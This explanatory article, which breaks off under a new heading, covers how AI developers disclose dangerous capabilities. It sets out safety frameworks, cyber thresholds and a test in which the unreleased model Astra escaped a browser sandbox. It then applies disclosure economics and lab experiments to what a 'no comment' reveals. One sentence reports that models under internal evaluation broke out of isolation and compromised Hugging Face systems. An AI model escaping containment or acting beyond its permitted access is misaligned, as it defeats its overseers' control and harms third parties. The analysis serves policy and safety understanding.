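# Disclosure norms for dangerous AI capabilities

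## What can a developer say about a dangerous capability?

Disclosure norms for dangerous AI capabilities are the rules and habits that determine what an AI developer tells others when one of its models may be able to help cause severe harm. Some are laws, some are promises that companies have published, and some are only the usual practice of press offices. They cover how much a developer reports, to whom and when, and what it does when it would rather not answer. Not answering is the harder part, because people draw conclusions from refusals as well as from statements.

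A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could help cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to harm on that scale: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research. A model can have a dangerous capability that no one has ever used for harm, and the same skill often has a legitimate use, as when security engineers look for the software flaws that attackers exploit.

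### Tests, thresholds and published reports

Developers look for dangerous capabilities by running tests called capability evaluations. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers before deployment, and sets in advance the score at which a model may have reached a dangerous level. When it wants more evidence, it adds slower work by people, such as having experts try to misuse the model or running laboratory studies. To measure the most a model can do, testers use a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds and give it the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a better way to get the model to use the skill. Testers can therefore show that a model has a skill much more easily than they can show that it lacks one.

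A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability that calls for stronger safeguards. Developers set their thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. These frameworks differ in name (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework) and in content. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine.

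OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a High model as one that can either write working zero-day exploits for remote use against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. A zero-day exploit is code that breaks in through a flaw still unknown to the people who would have to fix it. A Critical model can find and exploit such flaws, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world systems with no human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans a release.

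OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) illustrates these terms. It describes a test of Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, against a hardened web browser. Astra built an attack that ran when the browser opened an HTML file. The attack escaped the sandbox, the sealed compartment in which a browser runs web pages, and executed commands on the underlying computer. In a hardened operating system, Astra combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's rights into full control. The dangerous capability here is skill at building attacks, and the test is a capability evaluation. OpenAI concluded from this and other evidence that Astra had met the Critical threshold in its safety framework.

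That conclusion required judgment as well as measurement. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and their reliability, then either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for more research. The group sends its recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision on deployment. After testing ends but before the group reaches a finding, a developer may have alarming results but no official conclusion to report.

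Outsiders usually learn about a model's dangerous capabilities from its system card, the report a developer publishes with the model on its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI committed in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release. For major deployments, it promises to disclose the scope of the testing, the evaluations in each tracked category and its reasons for deploying. It also promises to describe the safeguards if the model is beyond the High threshold, though it may redact or summarise any of this to protect intellectual property or safety. These disclosures come at release, but a model can be dangerous and in daily use inside the company for weeks or months before then. During that time, the public depends on blog posts, interviews and replies to reporters.

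### Five facts that people run together

A developer can disclose any of at least five facts about a dangerous capability without disclosing the others: that it tested for the capability, that the model has it, how strong it is, how the developer obtained it, and who is using it. A headline such as "company has AI that can hack anything" combines several such claims.

A developer can say that it tests for a dangerous capability without implying that its model has it, since safety frameworks are meant to test before the danger arrives. Developers that report their tests don't always report what the tests showed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared what eight developers had published about their 2025 models. Meta reported evaluations of whether Llama 4 could help malicious actors with chemical and biological weapons, but gave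 no scope, method or classification. xAI published benchmark results for Grok 4 on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but did not assign the model a level. In both cases, readers know that the company tested for dangerous capabilities but have to judge for themselves how worried to be.

Whether a model has a capability is also a separate question from how strong that capability is. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached either of the cyber levels it was tested for but had passed an early-warning mark set below one of them, so it was true both that the model had some of the skill and that it was under the threshold. Strength also depends on which version of the model is tested. Some of the results OpenAI published for Astra came from a configuration for approved defensive security work, and the ordinary product refuses more requests. A developer could truthfully say that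 the model can write a working exploit and that the version on sale will not normally do so.

A developer can also disclose how it obtained the capability, which might come from general progress in coding, deliberate training on security tasks, or tools attached to the model. OpenAI's account of Astra covers what the model did and how the company tested it, but leaves out the training that produced the skill. An obvious reason to leave it out is that a recipe is clearly an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, while the bare fact that a model crossed a threshold may not be.

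An unreleased model may already have users. The company that built it can begin using it internally long before launch, which is called internal deployment. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, were running in OpenAI's internal evaluations with reduced safeguards. Outsiders may also have access before release. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will work with some OpenAI models not yet open to the public. OpenAI also announced that a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber functions first, but did not name the testers.

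### Six replies to one question

Suppose a reporter asks a developer: "Has your unreleased model crossed your top cyber threshold?" There are six things the developer can do.

- Confirm. OpenAI did this on 1 September 2026, when it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.
- Deny. In its framework of April 2025 OpenAI stated that it had no model with Critical capability in any tracked category. A denial carries a date, and Astra has since overtaken this one.
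- Hedge. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. A developer may then treat the model as having reached the threshold because tests could not show that it had not, which is a precautionary classification.
- Refuse under a stated policy. The developer has announced beforehand that it answers no questions of this kind, and it gives the same refusal whatever the truth is.
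- Refuse ad hoc. The developer declines this particular question on this particular day, with no rule behind the refusal. Companies do so constantly on smaller matters: OpenAI confirmed Astra's level and, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted, would not give a specific date for its general release.
- Say nothing. The press office does not reply, or the published documents pass over the subject. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of cyber evaluations in what DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published on their models. Silence of this sort can hide a bad result, a good one, or the absence of any test.

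Governments and armed forces have a standard way of refusing to say whether something exists or is true, which is to "neither confirm nor deny" it (NCND). In US information law, this is called a Glomar response, after the ship in an early case. The reply is meant to hide the answer by being the same whether the truth is yes or no.

Reserving the right to withhold details is looser than a policy of neither confirming nor denying (NCND). OpenAI says that it may redact its published results to protect safety or intellectual property. This lets it decide case by case, and a reader who notices a gap cannot tell from the policy alone what OpenAI removed.

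Even a plain yes or no depends on the wording of the question, because each developer defines its own "top cyber threshold". Anthropic ran extensive cyber tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, when, according to the Future of Life Institute, its framework had no formal cyber threshold. It could have accurately answered "no" without telling the reporter anything about the model. Thresholds can also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework it was using to assess Astra. A company may also work from two documents. In May, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It says that the older document may define catastrophic risk differently. A careful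 answer would therefore name the document and its version.

### Who is listening

The reporter is one listener among many, and a public reply reaches all of them at once.

The public wants to know whether it is in danger and whether anyone is dealing with the danger. OpenAI named the public, along with the safety and security communities, as the audience for its August warning about Astra. Regulators want enough detail to check whether the developer is keeping the law and its own promises, including detail that would be unwise to publish. Rivals want to know how far ahead or behind they are. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceding that publishing some of its internal measurements "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Investors want to know what the capability is worth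 and what it might cost, since crossing a threshold can mean a stronger product, a delayed launch or a lawsuit. Attackers want to know which model is worth stealing or tricking, and what they could use it for. Foreign governments want to protect their own networks and to judge what another country's companies, and perhaps its armed forces, can now do.

A single public statement can bring these wishes into conflict. Three days after OpenAI confirmed Astra's level, *Preparing for Impact* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), told technology organisations and security administrators to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks. A vaguer statement from OpenAI would have given them less reason to act. But anyone planning attacks could also learn from the announcement that a model with these skills existed and which company held it. OpenAI can withhold information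 from the public and share it privately with a regulator, but it cannot publish a warning that only defenders can read.

### When a refusal sounds like an answer

A developer facing such a mixed audience may well prefer a reply that gives nothing away, but listeners supply a meaning of their own. Suppose a company has answered "no" to the reporter's question about each of its last three models, but when asked about the fourth, it says that it does not comment on unreleased models. The model may have crossed the threshold, the tests may be unfinished, or a new lawyer may have tightened the rules for the press office. A reader who remembers the three earlier answers may take the change as a "yes". Another reader may take the same reply as a "no", assuming that a company with so powerful a model would be obliged to warn people or would boast about it.

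What a listener can infer from "no comment" depends on the company's response policy, the stated or habitual rule that determines its reply in each possible state of the facts. When a reporter asks whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it may have crossed it, it may not have, or the developer may be unable to interpret the results yet. If the company says "no comment" in all three states, the listener learns nothing about which one holds. If it denies whenever it truthfully can and says "no comment" otherwise, the listener can rule out the second state, and how much more likely a crossing then becomes depends on how probable each state was beforehand. Listeners seldom see the policy itself, only the replies it has produced so far. Within a year and a half, OpenAI has publicly denied having a model at the Critical level, hedged about having one, and confirmed having one. If it declines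 to answer about its next model, readers can compare the refusal with those three replies.

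## What can a listener infer from a refusal to answer?

That comparison has an exact form. A refusal changes a listener's belief only if the speaker is more likely to refuse in one state of the facts than in another, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change. Take the reporter's question about the top cyber threshold, and suppose that the true answer is either yes or no. Then:

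odds of yes after the refusal = odds of yes before it × (chance of a refusal if yes ÷ chance of a refusal if no)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is above one, the refusal is evidence that the answer is yes, and if it is below one, that the answer is no. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls news neutral if it is equally likely in every state. Neutral news doesn't change a listener's belief, whatever that belief was before.

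### The same refusal under different policies

Suppose a developer never confirms that a model has crossed the threshold. If the model has crossed, the developer refuses to answer. If it has not, the developer denies it with probability d and otherwise refuses. A listener who began with a 20% belief in a crossing should now believe in it with probability

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − d))

The 0.2 is the chance that the model crossed and the developer refused, and the other term is the chance that the model did not cross and the developer refused. The table gives the result for four values of d, with two other starting beliefs for comparison.

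| How often the developer denies when it truthfully can (d) | Belief after a refusal, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (0) | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Half the time (0.5) | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| Nine times in ten (0.9) | 34% | 71% | 91% |
| Always (1) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The developer uses the same words in every row, but the rows differ in how often it refuses to answer when it has nothing to hide. Each time it denies that a harmless model is dangerous, listeners can infer more from its next refusal.

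If developers like to advertise a capability, silence is instead evidence that they lack it. Suppose they announce the capability 90% of the time when they have it and are otherwise silent. The chance of silence is then 10% if a developer has the capability and 100% if it doesn't. A listener who started with a 20% estimate that the developer has it should drop to 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4%. The listener will be badly wrong about the one in ten developers with the capability that stay silent, but will have reasoned correctly.

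A developer can also answer most questions and still keep its refusals neutral, as long as it refuses equally often whether the truth is yes or no. If it confirms 90% of the time when the truth is yes and denies 90% of the time when the truth is no, it refuses 10% of the time in both cases. A listener who thought there was a 20% chance of yes before a refusal should then still think so afterward. The simplest way to keep the two rates equal is to refuse every time, which governments that "neither confirm nor deny" try to do.

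Listeners usually have to guess a company's policy. If a listener thinks the company is equally likely to refuse all such questions or to deny whenever it truthfully can, its first refusal raises the listener's belief from 20% to 33%, just as if d were 0.5. But if the company had denied a crossing for an earlier model, the listener could rule out the policy of always refusing, and the same refusal would raise belief to 100%. That is too confident, because policies change. If the listener allows a 10% chance that the company has switched to refusing everything, the figure is 71%. OpenAI has answered questions of this kind before, so a listener can treat a future refusal from it as neutral only by assuming that it has changed its practice.

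### Unraveling

So far, d has been an illustrative number. Economists have asked what d would be if speakers chose their replies to make the best impression and listeners knew it. Under strict conditions, everyone with something to report discloses it, because listeners take silence as the worst news. Economists call this unraveling.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether the only seller of a new product could mislead buyers by saying nothing about it. In his example, the seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted them, and the seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the label gives no number, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. Similarly, "at least six" must mean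 exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

The same logic applies to developers and test results. Suppose many developers have run the same safety test, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 (most alarming) to 1 (most reassuring). Each developer wants to look as safe as it can. If nobody publishes, listeners assume every developer scored the average, 0.5, so those who scored above 0.5 gain by publishing. Once they publish, the remaining scores all lie between 0 and 0.5, and listeners assume that a silent developer scored 0.25. Now everyone above 0.25 gains by publishing, which lowers the assumed score to 0.125. The assumed score halves each round until only the most alarming score remains unpublished.

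Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a short proof that the process cannot stop halfway. Let P be the score that listeners attribute to a silent developer. Developers above P publish, so all the silent ones are at or below P, and their average must be lower than P. Listeners would then be giving silent developers more credit than they deserved. The only value of P that avoids this contradiction is the lowest possible score.

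Grossman points out that buyers can reason this way without any experience of the seller, because they only have to ask who would gain by saying nothing. A developer with no record could therefore damage itself by declining to answer its first question.

A listener can treat a vague answer like silence. Suppose a developer with two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, truthfully says that its new model is not Critical. A reader who follows Grossman's logic will assume the model is High, since a developer with a weaker model would have said that it was below High. Milgrom extends the argument to a salesman whose customer can take in only some of the facts about a product. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the customer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. A sceptical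 reader of a system card could assume the same about unreported test results.

### What unraveling requires

Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) list three of the conditions in *Not Only What But also When*: everyone knows that the speaker has the information, disclosure costs nothing, and listeners can verify what the speaker discloses. Milgrom's version also assumes that the buyer can detect when the seller is withholding something. In addition, the speaker must know which results its audience will like, and listeners must follow the reasoning through to its conclusion. Laboratory experiments can test whether listeners do so.

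What listeners infer from a refusal to answer depends on which result they want to hear, because unraveling leads them to assume the worst. For regulators, the worst news is that the model is dangerous, so they take silence to mean that it has the dangerous capability. Investors who want the most powerful model on the market take the same silence to mean that it lacks the capability, because for them the worst news is that the model is weak.

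A developer can prove that a model has a dangerous capability more easily than it can prove that the model lacks one. Grossman's argument covers claims that are easy to check, such as a doctor's medical school and class rank, but not the boast "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." A developer can verifiably report that it ran a certain test and got a certain score, but a broader claim that the model lacks the capability is closer to the doctor's boast. A regulator should therefore be slower than an investor to assume the worst from silence, because a safe developer has less to gain by speaking if it cannot prove what it says.

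Grossman offers a partial remedy for claims that nobody can verify in advance, which is for the seller to guarantee the buyer against a failure that both can observe later, such as a car breaking down. Buyers then conclude that a seller who offers less than a full guarantee has something to hide. By the same reasoning, a developer would be more believable if it agreed to compensate anyone harmed by a capability it denies having. But this works only if people can trace the harm to the model, which is often difficult after a cyberattack.

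### When disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, showed in 1983 that unraveling stops partway if disclosure has a cost. In Smith's simplified version, a firm pays a fixed amount c to publish, so it publishes only if its result beats the credit for silence by at least c. The lowest result worth publishing, T, satisfies

T − c = average of all results below T

In this theory, silence looks more innocent when publishing is more burdensome. The evenly spread safety scores below the cutoff T average T/2, which gives T = 2c, where c is the burden of publishing. If that burden is as bad for a developer as a drop of 0.1 in its apparent score, developers below 0.2 stay silent, and listeners correctly assign them an average score of 0.1. If the burden doubles, the cutoff rises to 0.4 and the assigned score to 0.2. At a burden of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes and silence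 is neutral.

Disclosure may hurt a firm because the information is expensive to produce and check, or because of what rivals do with it. Smith separates two kinds of good news. News of a private innovation tends to discourage competitors, so a firm has good reason to announce it. News that the whole market is more promising encourages competitors to expand, so firms tend to keep it quiet. A developer that got a cyber skill simply by training a larger model has the second kind of news, because its rivals would learn that they could probably get the skill the same way. Smith also cites work by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, who found that company managers on calls with investors sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts, places and dates. The researchers attributed these refusals to a wish to protect proprietary information.

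Developers often also worry that disclosure might help attackers. Assuming a fixed cost of disclosure, which Smith notes is often criticized, makes a large difference here. A report that a model failed to write any working exploit gives attackers very little, while a detailed report of its successes might give them a lot. Suppose that publishing a score above 0.2 carries no cost and publishing a score below 0.2 is too dangerous. By the ordinary logic of unraveling, all the developers above 0.2 will then publish, and listeners will know that every silent developer scored below 0.2. A developer that withholds results "on safety grounds" can keep the details from attackers, but if those grounds apply only to alarming results, everyone can infer that its result is alarming.

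Smith also concludes that when disclosure is costly and listeners reason correctly, firms as a group pay for disclosure but gain no credit from it, because listeners' estimates are already right on average. A firm would therefore be better off if it could commit, before seeing any results, never to disclose them. But once it has a good result, it will want to break that commitment. Smith adds that such a commitment may harm society even where it benefits the firm, because others can use the information.

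### When the speaker may have nothing to report

Many refusals protect no trade secret. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. He argued that investors cannot be sure a manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one who has no information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, analysed the same situation and found that managers disclose good results and withhold poor ones.

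For a developer, the doubt is whether it has run the test. Keep the evenly spread safety scores, and suppose that a share q of developers have no result. As before, those with a score publish it if it is above some cutoff T. Listeners cannot tell apart two groups of silent developers:

- Developers with no result make up a share q of the total. Since nothing is known against their models, listeners would credit them with the average, 0.5, if they could identify them.
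- Developers with a score below T make up a share (1 − q)T of the total, and their average score is T/2.

A developer exactly at the cutoff gets the same credit whether it publishes or not, so T must equal the average over both groups:

T = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q)T × T/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)T]

Multiplying out gives (1 − q)T² + 2qT − q = 0, and the positive solution is

T = √q ÷ (1 + √q)

If a quarter of developers have no result, √q is 0.5 and the cutoff is 1/3. Out of 100 developers, 25 have not tested, 50 publish scores above 1/3, and 25 withhold scores below it. A listener should therefore think a silent developer is as likely to have never run the test as to be hiding a bad result.

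| Developers with no result | Lowest score worth publishing | Silent developers, as a share of all | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |

Even a few untested developers make it possible for many others to withhold their results. When only 1% of developers have no result, another 9% can keep quiet about theirs. This hurts the developers that have not run the test. When they make up 25% of the total (q = 0.25), they get a credit of 0.33, although their models are no worse than average. They would benefit from a way to prove that they have no result, but the developers withholding results would not.

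This also explains d in the yes-or-no question. Suppose a developer denies a crossing whenever a test has found none, and otherwise declines to comment. If there was no crossing, it refuses only when it has no test result, so d equals 1 − q. A refusal then raises a listener's estimate of the probability of a crossing from 20% to 22% if there is a 90% chance that the developer has not finished testing, to 50% if that chance is 25%, and to 83% if it is 5%.

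A "no comment" becomes more informative as testing proceeds. It means very little in a model's first week, but much more after the date when the developer's own safety framework requires results. The inference also depends on the company. OpenAI's framework calls for tests before deployment, so a listener can't attribute its silence at launch to a missing test. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud may be silent about cyber evaluations because they haven't run them.

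Running the test doesn't remove all doubt, because the result may be inconclusive. The working paper *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces high quality and keeps quiet about low quality, and buyers judge a silent seller somewhat less harshly than they would if every test were conclusive. Tests for dangerous capabilities can easily be inconclusive, since a model may fail a task because it lacks the skill or because the testers used it badly.

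Jung and Kwon found that when investors learn of bad news from another source, a manager may disclose a result he had been withholding to show that things are less bad than they fear. The disclosure also reveals that he had been withholding it. A developer might likewise publish a poor test score after press reports of a serious incident. Before the reports, the score was worse than what listeners assumed from the developer's silence, but it is better than what they assume now.

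Listeners can also learn from the date of a disclosure. Guttman and colleagues model a manager who may learn two results at different times and ends up disclosing only one. The share price ends up higher if the manager disclosed that result late, even though investors might be expected to reward early disclosure as a sign of openness. A manager who already held a middling second result in the first period would have released it then, so investors can infer from the early silence that this manager was not hiding one. Middling results are below the average that investors assume for an undisclosed result, so ruling them out raises that average. The finding depends on the details of a two-period model, and it would be rash to apply it to the date of a particular system card.

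These arguments all assume that the speaker wants to push belief in one direction. *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure* (Gao and Lu, 2024) models an investor who can bet on a share price before releasing evidence, and who can profit whether the price rises or falls. This investor always releases the first piece of evidence they find, so the market correctly takes silence to mean that they have found none. An outside testing group that gains attention from any striking result, alarming or reassuring, is in a similar position. Its silence is better evidence that it found nothing than the developer's silence would be.

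### When listeners want opposite things

A developer with a powerful cyber model may not know whether disclosure will help or hurt the company, because investors may see a valuable product where regulators see a reason to delay its release. *Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) shows that some firms in this position stay silent even when disclosure is free and everyone knows they have the information.

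Their explanation requires the speaker to be both unsure what the audience wants and risk-averse, meaning that it would accept a somewhat lower average payoff for a more certain one. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because a speaker that cared only about its average payoff could still rank the possible results from best to worst by that measure, and unraveling would proceed down the ranking.

An invented example shows how the two ingredients combine. Let a model's strength run from 0 to 1. If investors' reactions matter most, the developer's payoff equals the model's strength, and if regulators' reactions matter most, it equals one minus the strength. The developer thinks the two cases are equally likely. Disclosing a strength of 0.9 would give it either 0.9 or 0.1, and so would disclosing a strength of 0.1. If developers with very strong and very weak models all stay silent, listeners assume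 each model has the average strength, 0.5, and each developer gets 0.5 whichever audience matters most. Silence therefore gives the same average payoff as disclosure, but without the risk.

A developer with a middling model has no such reason to hide. If the model's strength is 0.5, the developer gets 0.5 from either audience by disclosing it. It will prefer to disclose if listeners dislike uncertainty and rate silence slightly lower, say at 0.45. Accordingly, Bond and Zeng find that firms disclose more when the audience is more risk-averse, and less when the firm itself is more risk-averse.

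In this setting, a refusal to answer makes it more likely that the model is either very strong or very weak. Suppose that model strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that developers with models below 0.3 or above 0.7 stay silent, and that the danger threshold is 0.8. A refusal then raises the chance that the model is over the threshold from 20% to 33%, and it raises the chance that the model is in the weakest fifth by the same amount. A regulator who thinks the model is dangerous and an investor who thinks it is weak could both cite the refusal as evidence, but neither would have grounds for much confidence.

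Bond and Zeng's summary of their work, *Silence is Safest* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, mentions a firm that does not know whether investors or a regulator will receive its disclosure. An AI developer is in a similar position, except that its public statement reaches both audiences at once, so it is uncertain about which reaction will matter more. If it could be sure that investors' enthusiasm would make up for regulators' alarm, disclosure would no longer be a gamble and the developer would lose its reason to stay silent.

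The summary also cites evidence that speakers behave in roughly this way. Luca and Smith found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Bederson and colleagues found that the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them. Neither finding is conclusive, because the best schools and restaurants may keep quiet for another reason, such as to show that they don't need to boast. *Voluntary disclosure of verifiable information with general preferences and information endowment uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2024) explains a similar pattern differently. Listeners do not know whether the speaker is informed, and a speaker who cares less than the listeners do about the true state discloses moderate news and suppresses extreme news.

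Bond and Zeng also find that firms disclose less when rules require all disclosure to be public. A developer that could report to a regulator alone would know its audience, so it would have less reason to stay silent as a precaution.

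## Do people actually draw those inferences?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a laboratory test of unraveling, found that people on average treat silence as bad news but underestimate how bad it is. Other researchers have found that people can judge someone very harshly for openly refusing to answer a question. These results concern different kinds of silence, and a developer can choose whether to say nothing or to openly refuse to answer.

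### Guessing a hidden number

In each round of the game, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to one player, the sender. The sender could report the number or send nothing, but could not lie. The instructions made clear that a blank screen meant the sender had chosen not to report. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. If unraveling were complete, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would take a blank screen to mean 1.

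The 324 participants, most of them undergraduates, played 45 rounds at Harvard Business School, each with a randomly chosen partner. Some kept one role throughout and others switched. One group saw the true number after every round, while the rest got no feedback. The table gives the results from Jin and colleagues' 2018 revision of their working paper.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
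|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average number behind a blank screen | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess on seeing a blank screen | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

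A receiver who inferred nothing from a blank screen would guess 3, the average of all five numbers. Without feedback, receivers guessed about 2.25, while the withheld numbers actually averaged about 1.75, so receivers made roughly 60% of the correction needed. A receiver who followed the theory and always guessed 1 would have been too low on average, because quite a few senders withheld a 2 or a 3.

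Senders understood this better than receivers did. In the group with fixed roles, senders estimated that receivers who saw a blank screen guessed 2.27 on average, which was almost exactly right. Hiding a 2 therefore paid slightly better than reporting it. Receivers in the same group thought that senders reported a 2 about 27% of the time, when the true rate was 42%. This is like setting d too low in the earlier yes-or-no example, where listeners who underestimate how readily a speaker shares a tolerable result will read too little into the speaker's silence. Most receivers either allowed for the senders' motives almost fully or hardly at all, a split that the average doesn't show.

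Feedback eventually brought receivers' guesses close to the true values. In the last 15 rounds, receivers who saw the true value each time guessed 1.50 on average, against a true average of 1.46. Receivers with fixed roles and no feedback were still guessing 2.18 on average, against a true average of 1.59.

Two other remedies did little. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the stakes by ten for one extra guess, receivers lost about the same share of the money they could have earned. The researchers also showed some participants how often senders had reported each number over the first 45 rounds, but these participants' guesses did not improve. Results in an early version of the study had looked more promising, and in a VoxEU column the researchers recommended publishing such disclosure rates as a realistic way to educate consumers. The revised results give little reason to expect that statistics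 on how often AI developers publish their test results would help readers interpret one developer's silence.

### A refusal that everyone can see

In the number game, people judge silence too favorably. John, Barasz and Norton (2016) found something close to the opposite in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, which reports seven experiments on people who decline to reveal facts about themselves. In one, described on the radio by Vedantam (2016), participants chose between a possible dating partner who had declined to say whether they had ever hidden a sexually transmitted disease from a partner and one who had answered. In another, according to Discover, participants playing an employer preferred a job candidate who admitted using drugs to one who left the question unanswered.

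People in the candidate's position often withhold information, so they do not foresee how harshly others will judge a refusal. John and colleagues traced the harsh judgments to a loss of trust. The penalty applied even when the hidden fact was flattering, such as a history of giving blood. The Harvard Gazette (2016) reports that even after participants learned that the withheld information was less unpleasant, they still preferred those who had confessed. They were therefore judging the decision to hide as well as guessing at the hidden fact.

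This helps reconcile the two sets of results. Jin and colleagues paid receivers to estimate a number, whereas John and colleagues asked people whom they would rather date or hire. A listener could underestimate how bad a hidden result is and still think less of the person hiding it. Likewise, a reader might distrust a developer that says "no comment" without becoming much more confident that its model has crossed a threshold.

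The silences also differ in how noticeable they are. John and colleagues argue that people now share so much about themselves that withholding has become "anomalous, conspicuous, and therefore suspect". Their participants saw a particular person decline to answer a specific question. Jin and colleagues' receivers saw a blank space on a screen. They knew what it meant, but nothing drew their attention to it. The experiments also differ in other ways, so they cannot show how much of the contrast comes from visibility alone.

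Outside the laboratory, an omission can be much harder to notice than a blank screen. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* gives the example of a firm that sells in Boston and New York but reports only its New York results to investors. An investor can draw a conclusion about Boston only if they know, or stop to ask, whether the firm sells there. Film studios sometimes keep a weak film from critics until it opens. Anyone can notice that the reviews are missing, though few people buying a ticket have asked the studio for them. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, whose work Jin and colleagues summarise, found that audiences do not fully infer that such films tend to be worse.

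A developer that leaves a failed safety test out of a system card may therefore face milder consequences than one that refuses to answer a reporter's question about the same test. This gives developers a reason to prefer omission. Outsiders can change that by asking publicly about the test or by listing what each company has left out, as the Future of Life Institute did with cyber evaluations.

John and colleagues found that people judge hiding harshly when it is voluntary. A company might therefore lose less trust if it could show that it had no choice, for instance because a court order barred it from answering. Calling a refusal "company policy" may help less, since the company chose the policy.

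### Vague answers

Many replies fall between full disclosure and silence. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) compared two versions of the number game, using numbers from 0 to 5, with 158 participants in Munich. In the precise version, a sender could report the exact number or nothing. In the flexible version, the sender could also report any range that included the true number, such as "between 2 and 5" for a 2.

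Senders with numbers from 2 to 4 most often gave a range that began at the true number and ran up to 5. A receiver who recognized this would guess the bottom of the range, while one who took the message at face value would guess the middle. The guesses clustered at those two points. Deversi and colleagues classified 57% of receivers as sophisticated because they rarely or never guessed the exact middle, and the other 43% as naive.

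A fully sceptical reader takes a developer's "not Critical" to mean High. If readers split as the Munich participants did, a large minority would instead assume a level in the middle of the range below Critical and underestimate the danger.

One drawback of forbidding vague answers is that some senders then say nothing. Senders disclosed something 75% of the time in the flexible version and 51.5% of the time in the precise one. Naive receivers' average errors were still about a quarter of a point smaller under the precise rule. Across all receivers the improvement was only 0.06 of a point, too small to distinguish from chance. It was larger and statistically significant when the researchers looked only at the 70% of exchanges in which senders behaved as the theory predicts, but they adopted that restriction after the fact. The evidence that precision protects naive readers is therefore stronger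 than the evidence that it improves everyone's understanding.

Deversi and colleagues also point out that speakers may be vague because they are uncertain. Forcing them to give an exact figure would make listeners too confident. Likewise, a developer may have good reason to report the result of a dangerous-capability test as a range.

### Answering a different question

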